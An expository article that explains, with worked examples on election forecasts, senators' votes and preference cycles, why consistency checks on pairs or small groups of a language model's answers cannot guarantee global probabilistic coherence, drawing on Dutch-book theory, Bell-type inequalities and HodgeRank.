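# Why pairwise consistency training does not guarantee global coherence

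## Coherence, Dutch books and consistency training

Consistency training changes a language model's weights so that its answers to related questions agree. A model usually answers each question in a separate session, without access to its other answers, so it can give rain tomorrow a 60% chance and a dry day a 50% chance. Developers can detect this conflict without waiting for tomorrow's weather, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%. Such conflicts are an attractive training signal because developers can use them without knowing the correct answers.

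The usual checks compare pairs, such as a claim and its negation, a question and its paraphrase, or a narrow event and a broader one that contains it. The goal of the training is for all the model's stated probabilities to be *coherent*, meaning that a single probability distribution yields every one of them. A model can pass every pairwise check exactly and still be incoherent. This is a fact about probability, so it holds for any model size and any length of training.

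### From related questions to a loss

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a pipeline for testing models, and consistency training follows the same steps until the last one. The pipeline starts from a base question, such as "Will candidate A win?", and a language model writes a related question, here "Will candidate A fail to win?". Another call to a language model rejects pairs whose wording does not have the intended relation. The forecaster answers each question separately, and a rule then scores the two answers together. For this pair it is the negation rule, one of ten that Paleka and colleagues use:

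P(A) + P(not A) = 1

Consistency training includes the score in the loss, the number that training reduces. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur et al., 2026) uses the squared violation (p + q − 1)², where p is the answer for A and q is the answer for not-A. Answers of 0.6 and 0.5 give a penalty of 0.01. The penalty has the same slope in p and q, so in this case it pushes both answers down equally hard, whichever is wrong.

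The full loss used by Yuan and colleagues gives a weight of 0.33 to the consistency penalty, 0.33 to the Brier score, and 0.34 to a term that keeps the revised forecasts near the original ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The consistency penalty also covers sets of outcomes where exactly one must occur, so their probabilities must sum to 1, and chains of events where each is broader than the last, so the probabilities must not decrease along the chain.

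Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the general form. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

where L(θ) is the ordinary objective for a model with weights θ, φ is a score for a group of answers taken jointly, and λ sets how much that score counts. The ordinary objective has to stay in because consistency alone has trivial solutions. A model that answers 0.5 to everything obeys the negation rule perfectly.

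The choice of score also matters. The squared penalty is the same for answers of 0.5 and 0.6 as for 0.89 and 0.01, since both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.1. Paleka and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, which penalizes the same gap more when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Their formula gives the first pair a score of about 0.01 and the second about 0.06.

Violations of the negation rule are easy to find in deployed systems. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) cites an audit of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The probabilities Jev gave for a label and its negation should have summed to 1, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times the noise between repeated calls.

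### De Finetti's theorem

The classical argument that incoherence is a fault is based on betting. Suppose an agent treats its probability for a claim as the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true, and will buy or sell at that price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a minimal example in which an agent has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. The agent pays 1.02 for the two tickets, exactly one of which will pay 1, so it loses 0.02 whatever happens. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets like this, each acceptable at the agent's own prices, that together guarantee a loss.

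By a theorem that goes back to Bruno de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937), the probabilities stated for a finite list of events are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) emphasizes that this is an equivalence, so if a search over all possible bets on the listed events finds no sure profit, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent.

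One direction of the theorem has a short proof. If a single distribution yields all the prices, then every bet at those prices has an average payoff of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets. A quantity that averages zero cannot be positive in every case, so no combination of bets guarantees a profit.

Conversely, incoherent probabilities always allow a Dutch book, which can be shown geometrically. A *world* is a complete, logically possible assignment of true or false to all the propositions. Each world corresponds to a point whose coordinates are 1 for true and 0 for false. The coherent probability assignments are the weighted averages of these points, and they form a convex shape with flat sides, the *coherent set*. If the stated probabilities lie outside this set, a plane separates them from it, and the coefficients in the plane's equation are the stakes of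 a Dutch book.

### How much a bettor can be sure of

Whether a Dutch book exists is a yes-or-no matter. The size of the loss means nothing by itself, because, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes, a bettor can make it as large as he likes by multiplying all the stakes. A useful measure therefore caps the total stake. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, define the *guaranteed profit* against stated probabilities p as

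$$G(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_i b_i\,(w_i - p_i)$$

Here bᵢ is the stake on event i (negative for a bet against it), and wᵢ is 1 if the event is true in world w and 0 if false. The sum is the bettor's payoff in world w. The minimum over worlds is the bettor's worst payoff for given stakes, and the maximum over stakes makes G the largest payoff the bettor can guarantee. A bettor can always stake nothing, so G is never negative, and by de Finetti's theorem it is zero exactly when p is coherent.

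The same number has a second reading, as a distance:

$$G(p) = \min_{q\ \text{coherent}}\ \max_i\ |q_i - p_i|$$

Suppose the answers are adjusted to be coherent in a way that keeps the largest change to any single answer as small as possible. The bettor's maximum guaranteed profit equals that largest change. The proof takes three steps. First, for fixed stakes, the payoff is linear, so its minimum over the coherent set occurs at a corner, and the corners are worlds. Letting the bettor's opponent choose any coherent assignment q instead of a world therefore leaves the minimum unchanged. Second, a standard minimax theorem allows the maximum over stakes and the minimum over q to be swapped. Third, for a fixed q, the bettor does best by putting the entire stake on the answer with the largest gap between qᵢ and pᵢ, and earns exactly that gap.

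For a claim and its negation, the formula reduces to |p + q − 1|/2. The agent with two beliefs of 0.51 loses 0.01 per unit staked, and lowering each belief by 0.01, to 0.50, makes them coherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses this expression as a loss term, so the training penalty equals the profit of a bettor who may bet only on that pair. For larger sets of answers, a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, computes G, and Andrews proposes using that value as a training penalty.

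The profit is hypothetical and measures incoherence. It depends on which events the tester asks about. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding events can raise G but never lower it, so a score of zero shows coherence only on the events tested.

### Three candidates at 0.3

Exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win an election, and a model gives each a probability of 0.3. A and B cannot both win, so coherence between their two probabilities requires only that they sum to at most 1. The model's answers for A and B fit a distribution with 0.3 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.4 on neither. The same is true of the other two pairs, so a bettor who may bet on only two of the candidates cannot guarantee a profit.

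A bettor who buys all three tickets pays 0.90 and collects 1. If each winning ticket instead pays one third, so that the stakes total 1, the guaranteed profit is 0.033, which is also the difference between 0.3 and the coherent answer of one third.

Adding questions about the negations does not expose the incoherence. If the model gives 0.7 to each of "A will not win", "B will not win" and "C will not win", each candidate's 0.3 and its negation's 0.7 sum to 1, and every other pair among the six answers is coherent as well. A loss made up of pairwise penalties is then exactly zero and does not change the weights. The loss would also be zero if the model gave 0.5 to every candidate and every negation, although the candidates' probabilities would total 1.5. Pairwise penalties cannot enforce the requirement that one of the candidates must win, because it depends on all three probabilities together.

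The pattern occurs in real model output. Andrews and Sarkar asked models for probabilities about a stock's next-day return, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. In one unusually incoherent case, the answers were 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1. Any two of these probabilities are compatible, but all three together are not, because the two narrow ranges make up the wide one and their probabilities sum to 0.7833, not 0.8167. Buying a third of a ticket on each narrow range and selling a third of a ticket on the wide one earns about 0.011 whatever the return is.

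### What "locally consistent" can mean

Answers that pass small checks often go by the name "locally consistent", and the phrase covers three conditions that are easy to confuse.

It can mean that every group of at most k answers is coherent on its own. The three candidates at 0.3 satisfy this for k = 2 but not for k = 3.

It can also mean that overlapping probability tables agree. Each group of propositions has a table giving a probability to every combination of true and false, and any two tables must match on the propositions they share. For groups of three or more, this is a stricter condition than coherence within each group. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to rain on Saturday, 0.5 to rain on Sunday, 0.2 to rain on both days and 0.6 to rain on at least one. Any three of these answers are coherent. But the table for Saturday, Sunday and "both" must give 0.2 to two wet days, while the table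 for Saturday, Sunday and "at least one" must give them 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4. The tables disagree, and the four answers together admit a Dutch book. Even when all the tables agree, the model can be incoherent. In the election, the table for each pair of candidates gives 0.3 to each of them winning and 0.4 to neither winning. Any two tables agree on the candidate they share, but the bettor can still make a sure profit.

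The remaining sense, which consistency training normally enforces, is that the answers satisfy every rule on a fixed list. How much incoherence this rules out depends on the list. A list that contains only the negation rule allows 0.3 for rain on Saturday and 0.4 for rain on both days, even though those two answers alone are incoherent. The four weekend answers above satisfy the separate rules for "and" and for "or" in Paleka and colleagues' list, but they fail its rule linking all four, P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

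Dragonevskiy conflates these senses under the name "k-local consistency". The paper defines the term over groups of limited size that are also instances of a listed rule, then equates this with a Sherali-Adams-style relaxation, a construction from optimisation theory in which overlapping tables must agree. A theorem about one of these conditions need not hold for the others.

### Preference cycles and the money pump

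Preferences can fail in a similar way. An agent's preferences are coherent when they all fit one ranking, and a *preference cycle* is a chain of preferences that returns to its start. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a cent to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It then has an apple again but is three cents poorer, and a trader can repeat the cycle. This series of trades is a *money pump*. Andrews cites work by Chadwick and colleagues (2025) that found cyclic preferences in language models that could be exploited this way.

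A pairwise check would not detect the cycle. The agent can give the same answer to "apple or banana?" and "banana or apple?" every time, which is what such a check would test, and any two of its three preferences fit some ranking, but all three together fit none. The pump assumes an agent that takes each trade as it comes. An agent that saw the whole sequence ahead might refuse the first swap, but its preferences would still fit no ranking.

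### Coherence is not accuracy

Andrews and Sarkar observe that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. More generally, Kato points out that a predictor whose answers always lie in the coherent set passes every coherence check, even if those answers are unrelated to the truth.

Incoherent predictions can still be well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In another of Kato's examples, an event happens half the time. The predictor gives the event a probability of 1 whenever it happens and 0 whenever it does not, but always gives its negation 0.5. Each set of predictions is calibrated, but the two probabilities for any one case sum to 1.5 or 0.5, rather than the 1 that coherence requires.

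Repairing an incoherence can also make a correct answer wrong. Yuan and colleagues imagine forecasts of 0.40 that a candidate wins by at least 1% and 0.50 that she wins by at least 5%. Winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%, so in a coherent forecast the second probability cannot exceed the first. The nearest coherent pair is 0.45 for both. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the repair makes the first forecast wrong. The total squared error still falls from 0.04 to 0.025, because the second forecast improves by more than the first worsens.

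Training can also go wrong on a larger scale. Dragonevskiy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on factual questions, with a penalty for negation violations and for answering the same question differently in different formats. In two of four runs, the model gained coherence but lost accuracy, and its accuracy on chains of simple inferences fell to chance. In these collapsed runs, some answers stayed at 0.5, while others were extreme and mutually consistent but unrelated to the facts. A follow-up experiment scored the probabilities against known facts, reduced the weight of the penalty and kept the best checkpoint of each run. Eight of its ten runs avoided the collapse.

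## Probabilities that pass every small check and still admit a Dutch book

A check on all three answers would detect the incoherence in the election where each candidate has a probability of 0.3. However, replacing pairwise checks with checks on larger groups, such as five or ten answers, would not guarantee global coherence. For every group size k, there are sets of answers that are coherent in every group of k and still open to a Dutch book.

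### Ten candidates at 0.09

Suppose ten candidates stand for election, exactly one of them will win, and a model gives each a probability of 0.09. Any nine of these answers total 0.81 and fit a distribution that gives the other 0.19 to the tenth candidate, so a bettor limited to nine candidates has no sure profit. All ten answers total 0.90, so a bettor can make a Dutch book by buying a ticket on every candidate, which costs 0.90 and pays 1 whoever wins.

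The same holds for n outcomes when the model gives each a probability p below 1/n. Any n − 1 of the answers are coherent, but a bettor who divides one unit of stake equally among all n tickets earns 1/n − p, which is 0.01 in the example. Probabilities that are slightly too high have the same effect. If each of the ten candidates has probability 0.11, any nine total 0.99, which is coherent, but all ten total 1.10, and the bettor profits by selling every ticket. Questions about the negations do not reveal the problem here either, because any nine answers concern at most nine candidates.

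The sum-to-1 rule in Yuan and colleagues' penalty would close this gap, but applying it requires the developer to know that the ten outcomes form a complete set and to check all ten together.

### Three senators

Incoherence can also escape small checks when every combination of answers is possible, so that there is no complete set for the developer to overlook. Three senators, X, Y and Z, will each vote yes or no on a bill. A model gives each senator a probability of 0.5 of voting yes. Asked about each pair separately, it gives a probability of 0.8 that the two will vote differently. These answers determine a full table for each pair:

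| | Y votes yes | Y votes no |
|---|---|---|
| **X votes yes** | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **X votes no** | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Every row and column adds up to 0.5, so the table is a valid distribution. The tables for X and Z and for Y and Z contain the same numbers, and any two tables give the same probabilities for the senator they share. The answers are therefore coherent within each pair and also meet the stricter local condition that the pairs agree where they overlap.

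But there are only two ways to vote, so in any world at least two of the three senators vote the same way. At most two of the three pairs can disagree, so the three disagreement probabilities sum to at most 2 under any distribution, while the model's answers sum to 2.4.

To exploit this, a bettor sells three tickets at 0.80 each:

- one that pays 1 if X and Y vote differently
- one that pays 1 if Y and Z vote differently
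- one that pays 1 if X and Z vote differently

The bettor collects 2.40. If the senators split two to one, exactly two tickets pay, and the bettor keeps 0.40. If they all vote the same way, no ticket pays, and the bettor keeps all 2.40. The guaranteed profit is 0.40 on a total stake of 3, or about 0.133 per unit staked. This profit per unit equals the gap between 0.8 and two thirds, the highest probability of disagreement that all three pairs can share.

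*Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) gives the extreme version of this example, retelling a story that the mathematician Ernst Specker published in 1960. A seer shows his daughter's suitors three closed boxes and asks them to predict which contain a gem. Each suitor opens two boxes that he marked as both full or both empty, and always finds one full and one empty. In the story, every pair of boxes disagrees with probability 1. The paper proves that no joint distribution fits the three pair tables, because each of the eight possible arrangements contains two boxes that match. It also gives two thirds as the upper limit on the average disagreement across the pairs under any joint distribution.

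Such answers would pass tests that researchers now apply to language models. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, estimated probabilities from the internal activations of 12 models, for individual statements and for statements of the form "Given x, P". They checked whether a single joint distribution could produce the estimates for each pair of statements. No more than 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent for any model and subject area. Making the estimates coherent took modest adjustments, with medians between 0.015 and 0.062 per probability depending on the subject area. These figures measure incoherence within pairs, and the three senators' tables would need no adjustment by that measure.

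### More senators

A check on all three senators shows that the answers of 0.8 are incoherent. To see what larger checks miss, suppose there are n senators, each with a probability of 0.5 of voting yes, and every pair has the same probability d of disagreeing. Whether these answers are coherent depends only on n and d.

In any world, some number m of the senators vote yes and the other n − m vote no. The pairs that disagree are those with one senator on each side, so there are m(n − m) of them. This product is largest when the two sides are as equal as possible, and it then equals n²/4, rounded down to a whole number. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs in total, so no distribution can give all of them a disagreement probability above

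$$d_n = \frac{\lfloor n^2/4 \rfloor}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Every d up to this limit is coherent. Choosing one of the most even splits at random, then tossing a coin to decide which side votes yes, gives the limit dₙ. Each senator then votes yes half the time, and because all pairs are treated alike, each pair disagrees with probability exactly dₙ. Mixing in worlds where all the senators vote the same way, with a coin deciding which way, gives any smaller d.

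| Senators | Pairs | Most pairs that can disagree | Highest coherent d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 0.600 |
| 6 | 15 | 9 | 0.600 |
| 7 | 21 | 12 | 0.571 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 2,500 | 0.50505 |
| 101 | 5,050 | 2,550 | 0.50495 |

The limit falls only at odd numbers. A group of four contains four groups of three, each of which can have at most two disagreements. Each pair belongs to two of these groups, so the group of four can have at most four disagreements, and a check on all four senators adds nothing to the checks on three. In *Leggett-Garg inequalities and the geometry of the cut polytope*, Avis, Hayden and Wilde (2010) cite a theorem of this kind by Michel Deza for every even number.

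Suppose the model gives every pair of senators a disagreement probability of 0.65. This is below the limit for three and for four senators, so the probabilities within any group of four are coherent, but it is above the limit of 0.6 for five. A bettor who sells a ticket on each of the ten pairs among five senators collects 6.50 and pays out at most 6, for a sure profit of at least 0.50.

This Dutch book needs all ten bets. Suppose we leave out the question about any one pair of senators, and call that pair Y and Z and the other three senators V, W and X. The remaining nine pairs can all disagree with probability 0.65, provided that Y and Z disagree with probability 0.15. One distribution that achieves this uses only the ten three-to-two splits. It gives probability 0.275 to each of the three splits in which the smaller side is two of V, W and X, and 0.025 to each of the other seven. A coin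 again decides which side votes yes. So a developer could check every group of nine of the model's answers, including those about single senators, and find no inconsistency.

With d = 0.505, the smallest incoherent group is far larger, at 101 senators. The limit on d is 0.50505 for 100 senators and 0.50495 for 101.

The pairs need not all have the same probability of disagreeing. Avis and colleagues describe a quantum system measured at five times, with two possible results each time. For a suitable choice of measurements, six of the ten pairs of results disagree with probability 0.875, and the other four with probability of about 0.219. Every group of three satisfies the inequalities that coherence requires, and for pair disagreements this is enough to make every group of four coherent too. Yet the ten probabilities sum to 6.125, and coherence allows at most 6.

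### How much the bettor can win

An incoherence that appears only in a large group may give a bettor very little guaranteed profit. If every pair among n senators has the same disagreement probability d, and d is above the limit dₙ, the guaranteed profit per unit staked is d − dₙ. The bettor earns at least this much by selling equal amounts of the bet that each pair disagrees. No strategy can guarantee more, because lowering every disagreement probability to dₙ makes the answers coherent.

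At d = 0.65, the bettor makes 0.05 per unit staked with five senators. At d = 0.505, the bettor has to sell 5,050 tickets on the pairs among 101 senators, collecting 2,550.25 and paying out at most 2,550. The profit is 0.25 on a stake of 5,050, or about 0.00005 per unit. The figures that Kato cites for the commercial model Jev imply that repeated calls differed by about 0.013. Detecting the failure among 101 senators in answers that noisy would take a very large number of repeated calls.

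If every smaller group is coherent and a group of n is not, the profit on that group is at most 1/(n(n − 2)) in this family, which is 1/3 for three senators, 1/15 for five and about 0.0001 for 101. The bettor can make more by betting on more senators than the smallest failing group contains. At d = 0.65, the profit rises from 0.05 on five senators to 0.145 on 101. But the profit is limited because d = 0.5 is coherent for any number of senators, since every pair disagrees with probability 0.5 if every senator votes by an independent coin toss. Checking larger groups therefore limits the loss within this family. When every group of 100 passes, d is at most 0.50505, and the profit can never exceed about 0.005 however many senators the model is asked about.

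Other sets of questions allow larger losses. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies contradictions in collections of claims taken from documents. One of its examples is a ring of yes/no variables. Each claim states whether one variable equals the next, and the last claim compares the last variable with the first. If an odd number of claims require a difference, they cannot all be true, but removing any one leaves a consistent set.

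Suppose a model gives probability 1 to every claim in a contradictory ring of n claims. A bettor sells the model a ticket on each claim at a price of 1. At least one claim must be false, so the bettor keeps at least 1 of the n staked. For a ring of five, that is a guaranteed profit of 0.2 per unit staked, three times the maximum for five senators when every group of four passes. The guaranteed profit per unit still shrinks as the ring grows, but more slowly than it does as the number of senators grows.

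In a large network of overlapping rings, the guaranteed profit need not shrink at all. Suppose we link random pairs among a very large number of senators, with many links for each senator. Short rings will be so rare that we can remove them all by deleting a tiny share of the links. However the senators then vote, at most slightly more than half of the remaining links join senators who disagree. Now suppose the model gives probability 1 to disagreement between every linked pair, and 0.5 to each senator voting yes. Its probabilities for any small group are coherent, because the group contains no ring and the votes can alternate along the links. But a bettor who sells the model a ticket on disagreement for every link collects 1 per ticket and pays out 1 on little more than half of them. The guaranteed profit is close to 0.5 per unit staked, and this remains possible however large the groups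 the developer checks.

The developer's one defence against rings that does not require larger checks is to ask about the unlinked pairs. Suppose V and W disagree for certain, and so do W and X. Coherence among these three then requires V and X to agree. Continuing around the ring this way leads to a group of three that cannot be coherent, whatever the model answers about the unlinked pairs. *Fine's Theorem for Leggett-Garg tests with an arbitrary number of measurement times* (2019) proves more generally that the inequalities for a ring of any length are equivalent to sets of inequalities on three variables. This defence does not help with the senators with d = 0.65, because the model has already answered for every pair.

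### Boole, Bell and Vorob'ev

The logician George Boole worked on such limits a century before anyone applied them to physics. Rosinger, in *George Boole and the Bell inequalities*, dates the first results to an appendix of Boole's *The Laws of Thought* (1854). Boole called the limits "conditions of possible experience" (*Spooky Action at No Distance*, 2016, citing his work of 1862). *Are quantum correlations genuinely quantum?* (2012) explains that he required the observed probabilities of several events to come from a single distribution over all of them. For a list of stated probabilities, this is the same condition as coherence.

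To find the limits, Boole gave unknown probabilities to the combinations of events and then eliminated the unknowns by algebra, according to *From Boole to Leggett-Garg* (2016). What remained were inequalities between the observable probabilities alone. *Extended Boole-Bell inequalities applicable to quantum theory* (2009) shows how this works for three yes/no variables. The probabilities of the eight worlds sum to 1, and certain pairs of worlds combine into events that mention only two variables. For the senators, one such grouping gives

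P(X yes, Y no) + P(Y yes, Z no) + P(Z yes, X no) ≤ 1

since no two of these events can happen together. When each pair disagrees with probability 0.8, each of the three events has a probability of 0.4 in its own table, and they sum to 1.2.

In 1964 the physicist John Bell derived an inequality of this type for measurements on pairs of particles. Avis and colleagues identify it with one of the conditions on three variables. In terms of votes, it is

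P(X and Y differ) ≤ P(X and Z differ) + P(Y and Z differ)

which must hold because X and Y can differ only if one of them differs from Z. *Bell's Theorem* describes Bell's inequalities as the conditions for three pair distributions to come from a single distribution over three variables, and credits the physicist Eugene Wigner with showing this in 1970. Rosinger argues that Bell's main contribution was not the inequality but the discovery that quantum mechanics contradicts it. Experiments have since confirmed the violation. Itamar Pitowsky later connected the two lines of work. As Abramsky (2020), in *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics*, recounts, Pitowsky treated Bell's inequalities as facts about convex shapes and related them to Boole's conditions. Those shapes are coherent sets for particular lists of questions.

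*Spooky Action at No Distance* points out that frequencies measured on a single sample can never violate Boole's conditions. If a researcher records the votes of X, Y and Z on the same hundred bills, each bill is a world and the frequencies are averages over those worlds, so they are coherent. They may not be coherent if the researcher measures each pair on a different set of bills. The same is true of a language model's answers when it answers each question in a separate session, because nothing ties its answer about X and Y to the same possible votes as its answer about Y and Z.

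In 1962 Nikolai Vorob'ev asked when probability tables that agree on the variables they share must have a common joint distribution. His answer depends only on which variables appear together in each table, not on the probabilities. In *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, Atserias and Kolaitis (2020) describe Bell's theorem as a case where the distributions are consistent in pairs but have no common joint distribution.

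## Preference cycles that no pair or triple reveals

Checking probabilities in groups of any fixed size cannot guarantee that they are coherent. For preferences, however, checking every group of three is enough if the agent has compared every pair of options and reported no ties, because any preference cycle then contains a cycle of three options.

### Drawing a chord

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A. It has also compared A with C. If it prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If it prefers A to C, the other five options still form a cycle without B. Each further comparison between options that are not neighbours in the cycle either produces a cycle of three or shortens the cycle by at least one option, so repeated comparisons must end in a cycle of three.

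A developer who checks every triple will therefore find a cycle if there is one, but pairwise checks will miss it, as they did with the apples, bananas and cherries.

The developer does not even have to go through the triples one at a time. In a triple that is not a cycle, exactly one option wins both of its comparisons. An option that wins w comparisons in total is the winner of w(w − 1)/2 triples, so the number of three-option cycles among n options is

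$$\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6}-\sum_i\frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}$$

In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) give an equivalent formula, which they credit to Kendall and Smith. To see its use, suppose a model ranks 100 options consistently, except that it prefers the last option to the first. Of the 161,700 triples, 98 are then cycles, one for each option between the first and last. A developer who picked triples at random would need 1,650 attempts on average to find a cycle. The win totals show the problem without sampling triples, because the top two options both have 98 wins. In a consistent ranking, the totals run from 99 down to 0 without a repeat.

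### Missing comparisons and ties

The chord argument fails if the chord's two options are never compared. Suppose a model compares n options arranged in a ring, each only with its two neighbours, and prefers each option to the next. The answers contain one cycle of length n and no shorter one. If we remove any single answer, the rest fit a ranking that starts just after the gap and follows the ring. Every group of n − 1 answers is therefore coherent, as it was for the ten candidates at 0.09.

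A developer who knows which options form the ring can expose the cycle with n − 3 extra questions. For six options, comparing A with C, D and E is enough. These chords divide the ring into four triangles. To avoid a cycle in the triangle A, B, C, the model has to prefer A to C. To avoid one in the next two triangles, it has to prefer A to D and then A to E. But it prefers E to F and F to A, so A, E and F form a cycle.

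Other extra questions may not help. Suppose the developer adds a seventh option, G, and compares it with all six, and the model prefers G every time. There are now six triangles, each containing G and two neighbours on the ring. G wins both of its comparisons in each triangle, so none of the triangles is a cycle, but the ring of six is still there.

Ties can hide a cycle too. If the model compares every pair among the six options but states no preference between options that are not neighbours in the cycle, no three options form a cycle of strict preferences. A check on triples may still find a fault, depending on what the ties mean. If a tie means that two options are equally good, then preferring A to B and B to C while rating A and C equal fits no ranking. Checking every triple for this kind of conflict is then enough to find the fault.

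A tie can also mean that the agent cannot compare the options. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tells this apart from equality by making one option slightly worse. An agent that rates an apple and an orange as equally good should choose the orange once the apple has a small bruise, but an agent that cannot compare them may still have no preference. If the model's ties mean that it cannot compare the options, its answers about A, B and C do not conflict, and the cycle appears only when the developer looks at the whole ring.

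### Graded preferences

A model can also state how strongly it prefers one option to another, for example by naming the number of cents it would pay to swap. Let Xᵢⱼ be the amount by which it prefers option i to option j, so that Xⱼᵢ = −Xᵢⱼ. These graded preferences are coherent when every option has a score s and each answer is a difference between scores:

$$X_{ij} = s_i - s_j$$

The differences then cancel around any loop of comparisons. Jiang and colleagues developed a method, known as HodgeRank, that splits any set of graded answers into three parts:

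- The *ranking part* consists of differences between scores. The method chooses the scores by least squares, to bring these differences as close as possible to the answers.
- The *triangle part* consists of amounts that circulate around groups of three options, all compared with one another.
- The *loop part* adds up to zero around every such triangle but not around some longer loop.

The parts are at right angles to one another, so the sums of their squares add up to the sum of the squared answers.

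Suppose a model prefers A to B by 4 cents, B to C by 5, C to D by 5, D to E by 2, E to F by 1, and F to A by 1. A trader who gives the model A can then swap it for F, F for E, and so on through D, C and B back to A, and charge up to the size of the model's preference at each swap. The model ends each round holding A again and pays up to 18 cents in total.

These six comparisons form no triangles, so there is no triangle part. The loop part spreads the 18 cents evenly, giving 3 to each comparison. Subtracting 3 from each answer leaves 1, 2, 2, −1, −2 and −2, which sum to zero and match the differences between scores of 5, 4, 2, 0, 1 and 3 for A to F. The squared answers add up to 72, with 18 from the ranking part and 54 from the loop part. The best-fitting ranking is A, B, F, C, E, D, but it describes the model's preferences poorly because three quarters of the total comes from a cycle.

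Now suppose the developer asks one more question, about A and C. The model's answers about B imply that it should prefer A to C by 9 cents, but it says 3. The answers then split as follows:

| Comparison | Answer | Ranking part | Triangle part | Loop part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B over C | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A over C | 3 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| C over D | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| D over E | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
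| E over F | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| F over A | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |

The answers for A, B and C conflict by 4 + 5 − 3 = 6 cents. Suppose consistency training penalises the square of this conflict and can adjust each answer separately. As with the squared negation penalty, training then removes the conflict by changing each answer by the same amount, here 2 cents. A over B falls to 2, B over C falls to 3, and A over C rises to 5. This removes the triangle part and leaves the loop part unchanged. The only triple that the developer can check now passes, but the model still prefers each option on the ring to the next, and the trader can still collect 14 cents per round.

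A loop part cannot exist if the model has compared every pair. If every triangle also adds up to zero, we can score each option by its margin over A. Because the triangles containing A add up to zero, each of the model's other answers is the difference between two of these scores. Jiang and colleagues point out that the same fact holds in currency markets. If every pair of currencies trades directly and no round trip through three of them makes a profit, then longer round trips don't make a profit either.

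Jiang and colleagues also prove that triangle checks are enough for an incomplete set of comparisons, as long as the triangles fill in every loop. Adding the seventh option G does this for the ring of six. When we add up the totals for the six triangles, the comparisons with G cancel and only the total around the ring remains. If that total is 18 cents, at least one triangle must be off by 3 cents or more. In a longer ring, the same total can be spread over more triangles, with a smaller error in each. Graded answers about G reveal a cycle that plain preferences about G did not. Jiang and colleagues note that their theorem has no counterpart for plain preferences.

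Triangles fill in more of the loops when more pairs have been compared. In the film ratings that Netflix released for a prize competition, more than 99% of the possible ratings were missing. Yet less than 0.22% of the pairs of films lacked a comparison, because at least one viewer had rated both films in nearly every pair. Jiang and colleagues therefore expect data with such dense comparisons to have no loop part. A training set in which each option is compared with only a few others may have one.

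### Choices from budgets

Economists usually infer preferences from purchases. An agent with a fixed budget sees the prices and chooses a bundle of goods. If it buys one bundle when it could have afforded another, it has *revealed a preference* for the bundle it bought. The purchase doesn't show whether the agent prefers that bundle to ones it couldn't afford, so such data always have gaps.

The *weak axiom of revealed preference* forbids conflicts between two choices. If the agent buys bundle x when it could afford a different bundle y, it must never buy y when it could afford x. The *strong axiom* forbids cycles of revealed preferences of any length. As Peters and Wakker (1996) recount, Samuelson showed in 1938 that an agent whose purchases follow a preference ranking must satisfy the weak axiom. Ville and Houthakker later proved that such a ranking exists exactly when the strong axiom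 holds. It remained open whether the weak axiom alone was enough. Rose proved in 1958 that it is enough when there are two goods, and Gale (1960), in *A note on revealed preference*, gave a counterexample with three.

A simpler example than Gale's shows how three goods make the difference. An agent has 2 to spend on each of three days:

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a banana | Price of a cherry | Purchase |
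|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | one apple |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | one banana |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | one cherry |

On day 1 the agent can afford an apple or a banana but not a cherry, and it buys the apple. On day 2 it can afford a banana or a cherry but not an apple, and it buys the banana. On day 3 it can afford a cherry or an apple but not a banana, and it buys the cherry. The three purchases together form a cycle, even though no two of them conflict.

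A check on three choices would find this cycle, but more goods allow longer ones. Suppose six goods are arranged in a ring, and the agent buys a different one on each of six days. Each day, the good it buys costs 2, the next good in the ring costs 1, and the other four cost 3. Each purchase reveals a preference only over the next good, so all six purchases together form a cycle, but no group of five contains one.

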